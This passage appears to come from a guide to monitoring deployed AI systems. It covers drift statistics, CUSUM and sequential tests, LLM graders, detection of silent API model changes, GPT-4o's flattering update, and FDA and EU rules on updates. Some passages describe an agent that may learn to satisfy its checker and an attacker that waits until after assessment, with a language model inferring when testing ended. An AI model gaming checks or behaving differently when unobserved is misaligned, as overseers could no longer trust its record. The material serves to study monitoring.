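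Published plans differ on how often to review a system. In *Policy Cards*, a clinical board reviews the triage agent every 14 days. Ardic and Dinc suggest monthly reviews for routine use, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* combines weekly or monthly reviews with extra ones after incidents, sudden shifts or updates. The interval should depend on how quickly a fault could hurt people and how quickly evidence accumulates. These often conflict, since a fault in the triage model could hurt someone the same day, but Hospital B may need months to collect enough ill patients to measure sensitivity. The hospital can then do a weekly check of signals that accumulate quickly and measure sensitivity less often.

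Alarms also need an owner with enough time to deal with them. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), which covers software that looks for suspicious access to shared health records, includes a checklist of minimum requirements: one executive and one operational delegate in charge, reviewers with protected time at least five days a week, and a backlog of no more than two weeks. A growing backlog is an early sign that the plan produces more alarms than the staff can handle.

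*Litmus* (2026), a tool that helps developers choose metrics, uses a language model to match each pre-release test to something the team can measure in live use and to point out tests with no match. It also requires a clear action for every alert. Teams could do the same by hand in an afternoon. If nobody can think of an action for an alert, the team should change or remove it, because people who get alerts they can't act on learn to ignore the others. Rao and colleagues quote one practitioner who was unsure "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

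### How many cases a check needs

Suppose a newer version of the triage model catches 90% of ill patients, and the hospital wants to notice if this falls to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% test) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size (80% power). The number of confirmed ill patients it needs is approximately:

n = [1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)]² ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 250

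The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Only ill patients count towards n, because sensitivity is measured only on them. Hospital B, where 2% of arrivals are ill, would need roughly 12,600 arrivals (the unrounded n, about 250, divided by 0.02), which would take about four months at 100 arrivals a day.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed ill patients | Arrivals if 10% are ill | Arrivals if 2% are ill |
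|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 690 | 3,450 |
| 85% | 250 | 2,500 | 12,600 |
| 88% | 1,470 | 14,700 | 73,500 |

Halving the size of the fall the hospital wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of arrivals it needs. Checking a subgroup separately also takes more arrivals. If a fifth of ill patients are over eighty, Hospital B would need about 63,000 arrivals to run the 85% check on that group alone, which would take almost two years. A supplier with ten similar hospitals could pool their data and finish in about nine weeks, but the average might hide a serious problem at one of them.

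The calculation treats the original 90% as exactly known. If that figure also came from a sample, the hospital would need about 540 ill patients in each period to compare the two periods. The calculation also assumes that the hospital tests the data only once, and repeating the same test every week would raise the chance of a false alarm. If a hospital can't collect enough cases, its plan should state which drops in performance it would probably miss.

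### Chatbots and agents

A general-purpose chatbot has no single task, and the questions people ask it often have no single correct answer. It usually falls outside the EU's high-risk categories, so its provider may be writing a plan that Article 72 does not require. Such a plan generally starts with a random sample of conversations, which people or software grade against written criteria, such as whether an answer was accurate or encouraged self-harm.

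Random samples work well for common faults but not for rare ones. If a provider samples 2,000 of a million weekly conversations and finds no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 conversations a week. The provider can add a second sample of conversations where faults are more likely, such as very long ones or those about medical questions. It should report the two samples separately, because the second will overstate the chatbot's overall fault rate.

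People can't read enough conversations at this scale, so providers use another language model as a grader. Suppose the grader catches 95% of bad answers but also wrongly flags 3% of good ones. In 10,000 conversations with 100 bad answers, it flags 95 bad ones and 297 good ones. The raw result would be 3.9%, almost four times the true rate of 1%. To correct it, people regrade a random sample of the conversations that the grader flagged and another of those it passed, which gives both error rates:

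true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (share of bad answers caught − false-flag rate)

Here that is (3.92% − 3%) ÷ (95% − 3%), or 1%. The provider has to repeat the human check whenever it changes the grader. If a new grader's false-flag rate were 4%, the raw result would rise to 4.9% and the chatbot would seem to have got worse.

Complaints can reveal problems that no one thought to include in the grading criteria, but they are not a fair sample. Workshop attendees told Rao and colleagues that users mostly ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Feedback from satisfied users can also mislead a provider. OpenAI found that users' approving clicks may have made GPT-4o more flattering. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* treats reports from users, partners and trusted researchers as a supplement to automated monitoring, which seems right.

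Privacy limits all of this monitoring. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and crimes, and removing names may not be enough to protect them, since times and details can still identify someone. Some providers analyse conversations only as grouped topics. Rao and colleagues describe a drawback of this approach in Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to study patterns in how people use Claude, which cannot definitively determine what a user intended by a request. A reasonable compromise is to let software group and grade most conversations, allow a few trained people to read a small sample under strict access rules, and delete the text once the results are recorded.

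Agents take actions as well as answer questions, so their logs should include each use of other software, the permission behind it and the result. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for agents that coordinate patients' care, tracks how often a safety check stops an action, how long tasks take and whether results differ between groups. If the figures get bad enough, an automatic circuit breaker reduces what the agent may do without a person. One of ClinGuard's alarms goes off when the approval rate reaches 100% without a recent policy change. A perfect record could mean that the agent has become very good or that it has learned to satisfy the component that checks it.

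### The dispute over cost

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that health care does far too little monitoring. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and want tests with known error rates that need fewer confirmed answers. Without such tests, a hospital may not know whether a dip in its dashboard numbers is real.

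The case against heavy requirements is mostly about who bears the burden. If reading one patient's record takes five minutes, confirming the diagnoses for Hospital B's 12,600 arrivals would take 1,050 hours. The hospital could instead read every record with an alert and a tenth of the rest. But the model would have missed only about 25 ill patients among some 11,100 without alerts, so the sample would contain two or three of them. One attendee at the NIST workshops also complained of waiting months for permission to run studies. Ardic and Dinc warn that strict expectations could fall hardest on small hospitals, some of which would first have to connect their record systems. The EU accepted part of this argument for companies. Firms with fewer than 750 employees and turnover of up to €150 million may use simplified technical documentation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

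Ardic and Dinc found few formal comparisons of what different amounts of monitoring cost and achieve, and did not make one themselves. They add that a hospital that avoids monitoring because of the expense may end up less safe. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* lists 14 sources that describe ways to reduce costs, such as smaller grading models and sampling that adapts to the situation, so costs may fall.

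Even a small hospital should probably record the model version, count alerts and overrides, and name an owner, because these steps take little work compared with the confusion they prevent. Confirming thousands of diagnoses for every tool is much harder to justify. It makes most sense where a missed failure could kill or seriously harm someone. Several hospitals with the same model could share the work.

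## Detecting that a system has got worse

A monitoring team has to decide whether a change in its figures is real. Error rates vary by chance even when a system is stable, and a system can get worse without any change in the figures being monitored. The choice of detection method depends mostly on what data the team has. Inputs are available immediately and are easy to check, but confirmed outcomes, which show accuracy directly, may take months to arrive.

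### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A team that has only inputs can check whether they still resemble those from before release. One common measure, familiar from credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts cases into bins, for example by patients' age, and compares each bin's share of the cases then and now:

PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

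Suppose Hospital A chose four age bins that each held a quarter of its patients before the system's release. A year later, the bins hold 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of its patients.

| Age bin | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Oldest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |

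The index is zero if no bin's share has changed, and any rise or fall in a share adds to it. Many teams raise an alarm at 0.2, so Hospital A's 0.23 would count as a shift. But that threshold is a convention and does not adjust for the number of cases.

Raj Shekhar Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how the number of records per day affects false alarms from PSI. He drew thirty daily batches of US census records from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all thirty days. With 100 it did so on 29 days, with 200 on one or two, and with 250 or more almost never. Chance explains much of this, because with ten bins and 50 records, random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 for a single variable, and the records had fourteen variables. Hospital B, with 100 arrivals a day, would do better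 to calculate PSI weekly.

Singh also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the shares of old and new cases that fall below each value and measures the largest difference. It gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in thirty at every batch size, and when he shifted people's ages by twenty years, it detected the change on up to 90% of days. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, gave equally few false alarms but almost never detected the shift, so a team that compared only false alarms might have chosen it. These results come from one dataset, default settings and a shift in a single variable.

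PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test usually check one variable at a time, so they miss changes in how variables combine. Hospital A could have as many patients over eighty and as many night arrivals as before, but the over-eighties might now come mostly at night. To detect this, a team can train a second model to tell old cases from new ones. If that model does clearly better than guessing, the cases have changed. In Singh's test, this method caught only the larger shifts.

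### Why input drift and accuracy can differ

The shift in the table gives a PSI of 0.23 whether or not the triage model's overall error rate rises. If the model is wrong for 5% of patients in each of the four age bins, its overall error rate stays at 5% after the shift. If instead all its errors fall in the oldest bin, where it is wrong for 20% of patients, its overall error rate rises from 5% before release to 8%, because that bin has grown from 25% to 40% of arrivals.

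Accuracy can also fall while PSI stays at zero. If Hospital A's doctors adopt a broader definition of serious infection, the model will miss more of the patients who now count as ill. No test on inputs alone can detect this, because the same kinds of patients still arrive with the same readings.

Checking a system's accuracy does not replace checking its inputs. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged and found that performance alone was a poor proxy for drift in the images. A model may cope with the first unfamiliar cases and fail on later ones, so an early warning that inputs have changed has some value even while accuracy holds.

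Some newer methods are designed to ignore harmless shifts. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises ordinary shift detectors for raising alarms when performance has not suffered. Its method, D3M, tracks disagreement between models instead of measuring the shift in the inputs. D3M is mathematically guaranteed to raise few false alarms under harmless shifts. It does not need confirmed answers, but without them it could not detect the doctors' new definition.

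*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* tested input checks on data from 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Without using confirmed outcomes, the checks detected shifts in demographics, admission sources and important laboratory tests. Retraining the model when drift appeared improved its performance during the pandemic. For most teams, though, the best response to an input alarm is to confirm some outcomes early.

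### Outputs and records of use

A model's outputs are available as soon as its inputs are, and they show whether the model is responding differently. When Hospital A's triage model was released, it flagged 17% of arrivals. If it now flags 25%, either more patients are ill or the model is raising more false alerts. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* notes that a widely used sepsis model issued more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the extra alerts probably disrupted care.

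Counting how often an algorithm runs can reveal that it has stopped working entirely. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built itself and that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff receive a weekly email with the number of runs and plot the counts against limits based on earlier years. For two algorithms, the count dropped to zero. In one case, technologists had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the scans no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, a change to the hospital's computer systems had cut the connection. In both cases, there were no new data from which to calculate a drift statistic.

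Cook and colleagues noticed the failures within about a week because they check weekly, but they do not report how many of their alarms were false. One alarm about unusually heavy use was caused by a new user clicking on the wrong results. The model had not changed, but the clinic improved its training material for users.

### Control charts and CUSUM for confirmed outcomes

Confirmed outcomes show directly whether answers were right. They can disappear when AI takes over a task, because nobody then does the second reading that used to reveal errors. For software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of those X-rays anyway.

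The oldest tool for outcomes is the control chart. The team plots the error rate for each period and draws limits around the baseline, usually three standard errors away. If a model was wrong in 5% of cases at release and the hospital confirms 200 cases a week, the upper limit is:

5% + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200) ≈ 9.6%

A week crosses the chart's limit if it has 20 or more errors. This works for sudden failures, but the chart tests each week separately, so if the true error rate crept up to 7% and stayed there, only about one week in fifteen would cross the limit.

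Some AI systems deteriorate slowly. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model used throughout the US Veterans Health Administration. Over time, a smaller share of its positive predictions were correct, and false positives increased.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from one case to the next. The team first decides which error rate it fears. If the baseline is 5% and the feared rate is 10%, an error is twice as likely under the feared rate, so it adds ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05), or 0.69, to a running total. A correct case is slightly less likely under the feared rate, so it changes the total by ln(0.90 ÷ 0.95), or −0.05. The total never drops below zero. Here is a bad run of ten cases, with an alarm set at 3:

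| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | correct | error | correct | correct | error | correct | error | error | correct | error |
| Total | 0 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.92 | 2.61 | 2.56 | 3.25 |

The alarm goes off at the tenth case. Real deterioration is usually less dramatic. With one error in every ten cases, the total rises by about 0.2 per ten cases. With one error in twenty, the correct cases outweigh the error and the total keeps returning to zero. Without the floor at zero, a good year would build up a large negative total, which errors from a new problem would have to cancel before the alarm could go off.

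A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. At a threshold of 3, a doubled error rate sets off the alarm after a little over 100 cases on average, but a stable model also gives a false alarm about every thousand cases. At a threshold of 5, detection takes about 200 cases, and false alarms are more than 10,000 cases apart on average.

### A trial with chest X-rays

Teams can also run a CUSUM on outputs when they lack confirmed answers. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) did this in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* for two commercial tools that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays. They fed stored images from two NHS trusts through the tools to imitate live use. For each abnormality, a statistical model used the patient's age and sex to estimate how likely the tool was to report it. The CUSUM accumulated evidence that the odds of a report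 had doubled or halved. They simulated 5,000 stable histories per abnormality and set each alarm limit so that about 5% would cross it.

The first tool began to report one abnormality more often than expected and two others less often. The second tool had a single alarm. Luis and colleagues warn that some of these alarms may be due to chance, since they ran many charts without correcting for how many they ran. Forty charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce two false alarms on average. Neither vendor updated its tool during the study and nobody established the correct answers, so the study could not measure how long a real fault would take to detect.

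The researchers also tracked whether people accepted the tools' results. At each trust, four readers each judged 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement with the tool stayed flat at one trust and rose from about 70% to just over 80% at the other, according to a model of all four readers together. No individual reader's CUSUM crossed its limit, however. Rising agreement is as ambiguous as a fall in overrides, because the readers may have learned when the tool was right.

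The platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract the second trust's data too late, so they could analyse inputs and outputs only from the first trust. The researchers, some of whom work for the company that makes the platform, present the trial as evidence that such monitoring is feasible. That seems fair, but the trial does not yet show that the monitoring catches failures.

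### Why repeated tests give false alarms

Many teams simply run an ordinary significance test every month. A 5% chance of a false alarm each time sounds acceptable. With twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Testing many variables also makes false alarms more likely. Testing 14 independent variables once each at the 5% level gives a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that daily testing at this level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year, even if the model is stable.

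The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the twelve monthly tests uses about 0.4%. This keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5% but makes real changes harder to detect. Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms in his experiment, but his detailed results show the same number of alarm days with and without it. The correction also requires setting the number of tests in advance, which a hospital can't do if it plans to monitor a model for as long as it is in use.

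### Tests that stay valid at any time

*WATCH* (2025) traces statistical tests for data that arrive over time back to at least 1945, when Abraham Wald published his sequential test. Recent versions let a team check the data after every case and stop at any time, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit.

They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. A bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on each case. With the same 5% and 10% error rates as before, an error doubles the money and a correct case multiplies it by 0.947 (0.90 ÷ 0.95). If the true error rate is still 5%, the bettor gains nothing on average, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money reaches 20 units is then at most one in twenty, no matter how long the betting goes on. The team therefore raises an alarm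 at 20 units. More generally, a threshold of 1/α keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α.

The arithmetic is almost the same as for the CUSUM, since the logarithms of 2, 0.947 and 20 are 0.69, −0.05 and 3.0. However, the CUSUM's floor at zero amounts to topping the bettor's money back up to one unit whenever it falls lower, so a false alarm is certain to come eventually. Without the floor, the money shrinks while the model works well, so after 10,000 stable cases the model would have to run at the doubled error rate for about 8,000 more before the bettor reached 20 units.

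Farran reduces this delay by splitting the first unit among bets that start at every possible case, with smaller amounts for later starts. In the example, that cuts the wait from 8,000 cases to roughly 1,000. The CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would need only about 200, but it would give a false alarm about every 10,000 cases. A CUSUM therefore suits a hospital where a false alarm takes up an afternoon of somebody's time. The stricter guarantee justifies the longer delay when an alarm would take the system out of service or start a dispute with the supplier.

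Farran tested the method on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. The method detected changes about as often as the best of seven established detectors, but took much longer when the change affected only part of the inputs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that nobody had yet used tests of this family to judge governance evidence, so auditors will probably still find control charts or plain monthly tests in most organisations.

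### Making a few confirmed answers go further

A sequential test on error rates still needs confirmed outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of confirmed outcomes with many labels from another model, and uses the confirmed outcomes to correct that model's mistakes. Suppose the error rate over 10,000 cases is 6% according to the model's labels. On 300 cases that doctors have also checked, the rate is 5% according to the model's labels and 8% according to the doctors. The model's labels understate the rate by three percentage points, so the estimate for the 10,000 cases becomes 9%.

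The method raises an alarm when the lowest plausible error rate since release exceeds the highest plausible rate before release by more than an agreed tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds even if the machine labels are inaccurate, though inaccurate labels save little time. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image recognition, on a language model graded by another language model, and on a telecommunications task, and found that it detected harmful shifts sooner than a method that used only the true labels.

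Because the error rate is an average over the whole period since release, a long good record can hide a new problem. If a model's error rate was 5% for 10,000 cases and then rose to 10%, the average would take about 6,700 more cases to reach 7%, the limit under a two-point tolerance. A team could shorten this delay by restarting the average at fixed dates, as long as it divides its allowance for false alarms among the restarts.

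### When bad cases become part of the baseline

Some monitors compare each new case with all the earlier ones, including those since release. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how, after a change, the altered cases gradually join the comparison group and later ones start to look typical. Farran's monitor has the same weakness, so if it doesn't detect a change within a limited period, it may never detect it.

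*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor that predicts when a robot is about to fail at a task. The monitor adjusts its alarm threshold during use, but only after successful attempts. With this restriction, it flagged 94% of failures and gave false alarms on 8% of successful attempts. When it was allowed to adjust after every attempt, it gave almost no false alarms but flagged only 29% of failures.

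In most of the simulated tests, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the 10% target, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when several conditions changed at once. On one set of tasks, the monitor flagged 48% of failures before even the fastest successful attempt would have finished, compared with 39% for a version that did not adjust. The study had only five real robot runs for calibration, too few to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, so it reports no false-alarm rate outside simulation. A team that updates its own baseline should likewise use only cases that someone has confirmed as good.

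### Silent changes in a rented model

The company behind the hiring tool rents its language model, so the model could change without the company's knowledge. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to check. The researchers send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, together with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers compare averages. In their tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternative methods.

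The researchers then monitored 189 models on live services every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's answers with the previous day's and counted a change only if the difference was large and at least twelve standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per model per year. Nearly all were in models whose weights are public, which customers might expect to stay the same. None of the four providers they asked confirmed a change (two did not reply and two said they could not share details), so the number of false alarms is unknown.

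Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the models they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return the probabilities. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) needs only ordinary text replies to a fixed set of prompts, and accumulates evidence with the kind of betting test described above. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also works without access to the model's internals, and lists additional training, compression and changed hidden instructions among the changes a customer may face.

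An alarm from any of these methods means that the model has changed, and it may well have improved. The software company would still have to rerun its fairness and accuracy tests to find out whether it has.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A team can follow all this advice and still fail to measure the behaviour that gets worse. OpenAI's account of 2 May describes the checks the company ran before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o: test sets for mathematics, coding and personality, safety tests, hands-on trials by staff, and a comparison in which a small share of users tried the new version. The test results and the users' reactions were favourable. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody on the hands-on trials had been told to look for flattery, and none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI released the update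 anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models has a whole section against sycophancy, so OpenAI had written down the right criterion. It also had researchers working on related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The criterion therefore had no measure or threshold, and nobody was responsible for checking it.

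The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Detection took around three days, which is faster than most of the methods above but slow for a service as widely used as ChatGPT.

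A better statistical test on the same figures would not have helped, because users' approval was one of the signals in favour of release. A CUSUM set to detect a fall in approval would have stayed at zero. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics are good. That seems right, but hindsight makes it easy to say that the testers' unease should have counted for more, and OpenAI has not published how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. A team that wants to rely on such judgements should record them before each release and compare them with what happens.

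### When the system or its users adapt

The calculations so far assume that people and systems behave the same way whether or not they are being measured, but people often behave differently. If a hospital ranks nurses by how often they override the triage model, some will change what they click without reading the alerts any more carefully, and the override rate will stop being useful. Providers can adapt as well. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could recognise their one-letter request and return a stored answer. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes the check more expensive, whatever the reason for the rule.

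Inderjeet Singh worked out how bad the consequences can be when an attacker adapts, in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026). The attacker leaves an AI agent or robot alone until it has passed its assessment and only then interferes, much as defeat devices in some cars kept emissions low during official tests. A longer or cleverer test doesn't help, because there is nothing to find during the assessment.

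The expected harm depends on what happens after a system passes. Suppose an assessor passes 95% of sound systems, and a pass allows 1,000 tasks without further inspection. If harmful events occur in 2% of tasks normally and 20% under attack, an attacker who waits until after the pass can expect to cause 1,000 × (0.20 − 0.02) × 0.95, or 171, extra events. The attacker has the same opportunity under any other test that passes 95% of sound systems.

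The result depends on several assumptions. The attacker must know that the system has passed before choosing the next action. This is less demanding than it looks, because in one experiment a language model in the attacker's role worked out from unreliable hints when the assessment had ended. The attacker must also still have access to the system at that point, and the pass must be permanent, with no inspection afterwards. Until the pass, everything the assessor can see must follow exactly the same statistical pattern as in a system nobody has attacked. This might not hold if the assessor could also inspect the attacker's means of access. The result doesn't make routine monitoring pointless, because the timing of ordinary drift doesn't depend on when a system passes.

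Continuing to monitor a system after it passes an assessment can limit violations if someone can withdraw the pass. With a suitable sequential test, the number of events above an agreed rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so a hundred times as many tasks would allow about ten times as many extra events instead of a hundred times as many. In an experiment where the attacker could see the monitor's rule and its current total, such monitoring reduced violations from 12 to about 4 per 24 planned tasks. The agents also completed fewer tasks, because a system that lost its pass had to stop.

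## Deciding when an update needs fresh approval

An approval covers only the version of a system that was assessed. If the supplier of the triage model retrains it, nurses may soon rely on software that no regulator has seen. Requiring a new approval for every change would keep known faults in use while the supplier waited for a decision. But if updates never needed approval, a supplier could sell a substantially different product from the one that was approved.

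The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) adds that device rules have typically covered "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning, so its outputs may come to differ from those the regulator expected. The US and the EU have reached similar compromises that let a company describe some future changes when it first has a product assessed, and then make them without another assessment.

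### Planning changes in advance under US rules

In the US, the document that describes these changes is a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA authorises it together with the device, and the manufacturer may then make the listed changes without a new application. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced the FDA's 2024 edition. Both editions describe the same three parts:

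| Part of the plan | What it contains | Entry for the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, and whether software or people will carry it out | Retrain once a year on recent adult patients to reduce false alerts |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance | Fewer false alerts than the original; sensitivity at most five percentage points lower |
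| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change alone and of all changes together | Retraining could miss more infections in patients over eighty, so test them separately |

In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous one and the original, because small losses could otherwise add up. If each update may lower sensitivity (the share of ill patients the system catches) by two percentage points, five updates could lower it from 80% to 70% without any of them failing a test. Manufacturers should not release a version that fails for a reason they can't resolve.

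The FDA wants plans to contain a limited number of specific, testable changes. These can include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving the device for a subgroup of its existing patients. A plan can't change the device's intended use, and the FDA thinks most changes to its indications (the conditions and patients it is for) are too hard to judge in advance. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on those updates.

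In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a monitor sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, so a version that passes the agreed tests needs no new application. In another scenario, the manufacturer discovers that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. To claim this ability, the manufacturer must apply again, because the plan has no method for testing predictions.

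A change listed in the plan probably still needs a new application if it departs from the plan's protocol, and selling the device without one could lead the FDA to seize it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August edition includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs an application.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers use a device's labelling to tell users that the device uses machine learning, has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and may need updates that alter its performance, inputs or use. After a change, manufacturers should add a summary of current performance and a description of the data behind the update. The labelling should not mention changes that have yet to reach the user's version. These are recommendations, but the law lets the FDA require labelling and notices as part of a plan.

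In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator published five joint principles for such plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. The principles are not binding, and they don't make one country's authorisation valid in another. But a manufacturer that sells in all three countries can use them to draft one plan and adapt it for each regulator.

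### Why few devices have a plan

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* by Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis and colleagues. They identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and the FDA granted the first in the third quarter of 2023.

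Of the plans, 90% reported a list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a way to notify users and 72% an impact assessment. The researchers worked from FDA databases, so some plans may contain elements that their public summaries omit. Of the plans with a way to notify users, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% a notice in the software, 30% direct correspondence and 18% release notes. Just over half combined at least two methods, which seems wise, since a nurse who has used a device for a year is unlikely to reread the instructions.

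Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible "missed opportunity" for improving devices. They find that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and conclude that unidentified barriers remain. The figure may also be low for simpler reasons. The plans are optional, as the FDA points out, and its guidance was only a draft for most of the study period. The final version came in December 2024. Some manufacturers may not have intended any major changes, or may have preferred to apply again later instead of designing tests for a model they had not yet built. The FDA may also authorise a device after its manufacturer withdraws an unsatisfactory plan, so the 43 would not include those plans.

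The delay in the guidance probably explains part of the low uptake. If the delay was the main cause, the share of devices with plans should have risen in 2025 and should keep rising. A better measure of uptake than the overall 5.4% would be the share with plans among devices that later had a change a plan could have covered. If most of the 751 devices without plans never had such a change, their manufacturers lost very little by not having one.

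### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the AI Act, a provider must show that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before selling it, through a procedure called conformity assessment. The provider must repeat the procedure after a substantial modification. As Ferrario explains, this is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the modified system as a new one.

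Planned changes are exempt, much as they are under a PCCP, if the provider described them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The FDA reviews every PCCP, but under the AI Act the provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself. "Fresh approval" then means repeating its own checks, and the provider also decides whether an update counts as planned. Medical devices often need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products.

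The word "affects" is ambiguous. Suppose an update lowers the triage model's sensitivity from 80% to 79%, and the provider had promised at least 75%. One could argue that compliance is unaffected because the model still meets its threshold, or that any change in accuracy affects it. The EU's Machinery Regulation is clearer because a change counts only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk. The AI Act does not limit the test to changes for the worse, so on a literal reading even an improvement could require a new assessment.

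A sensible rule of thumb is to ask whether the existing evidence would still convince an assessor who knew about the update. If not, the provider should at least rerun the affected tests before deciding that no new assessment is needed, and record its reasons.

### Systems already on the market

The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market comes from Article 111(2), which the European Union amended in July 2026. According to a recital in the amending regulation, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit before the high-risk rules start may keep selling others of the same type and model afterwards without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same.

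If the hiring tool's provider switches to a new language model in November 2027 and puts that version on the market before the rules start on 2 December, the tool should keep its exemption. The same switch in January 2028 would probably end the exemption, and the provider would have to meet all the high-risk requirements. Providers therefore have a reason to postpone improvements, including some that would make a system safer.

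Systems for public authorities lose the exemption by 2 August 2030. If the company also made the tool for town councils, leaving the design unchanged would only delay its duties for that use.

Article 111 refers to "significant changes" in design, not to substantial modification. Recital 177 of the original Act treats the two as equivalent in substance, but they don't match exactly. An exempt system has never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so its provider has no assessed list of planned changes to rely on. Annual retraining that wouldn't require a new assessment for a newer product could therefore end an older one's exemption.

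### When a changed system is still the same system

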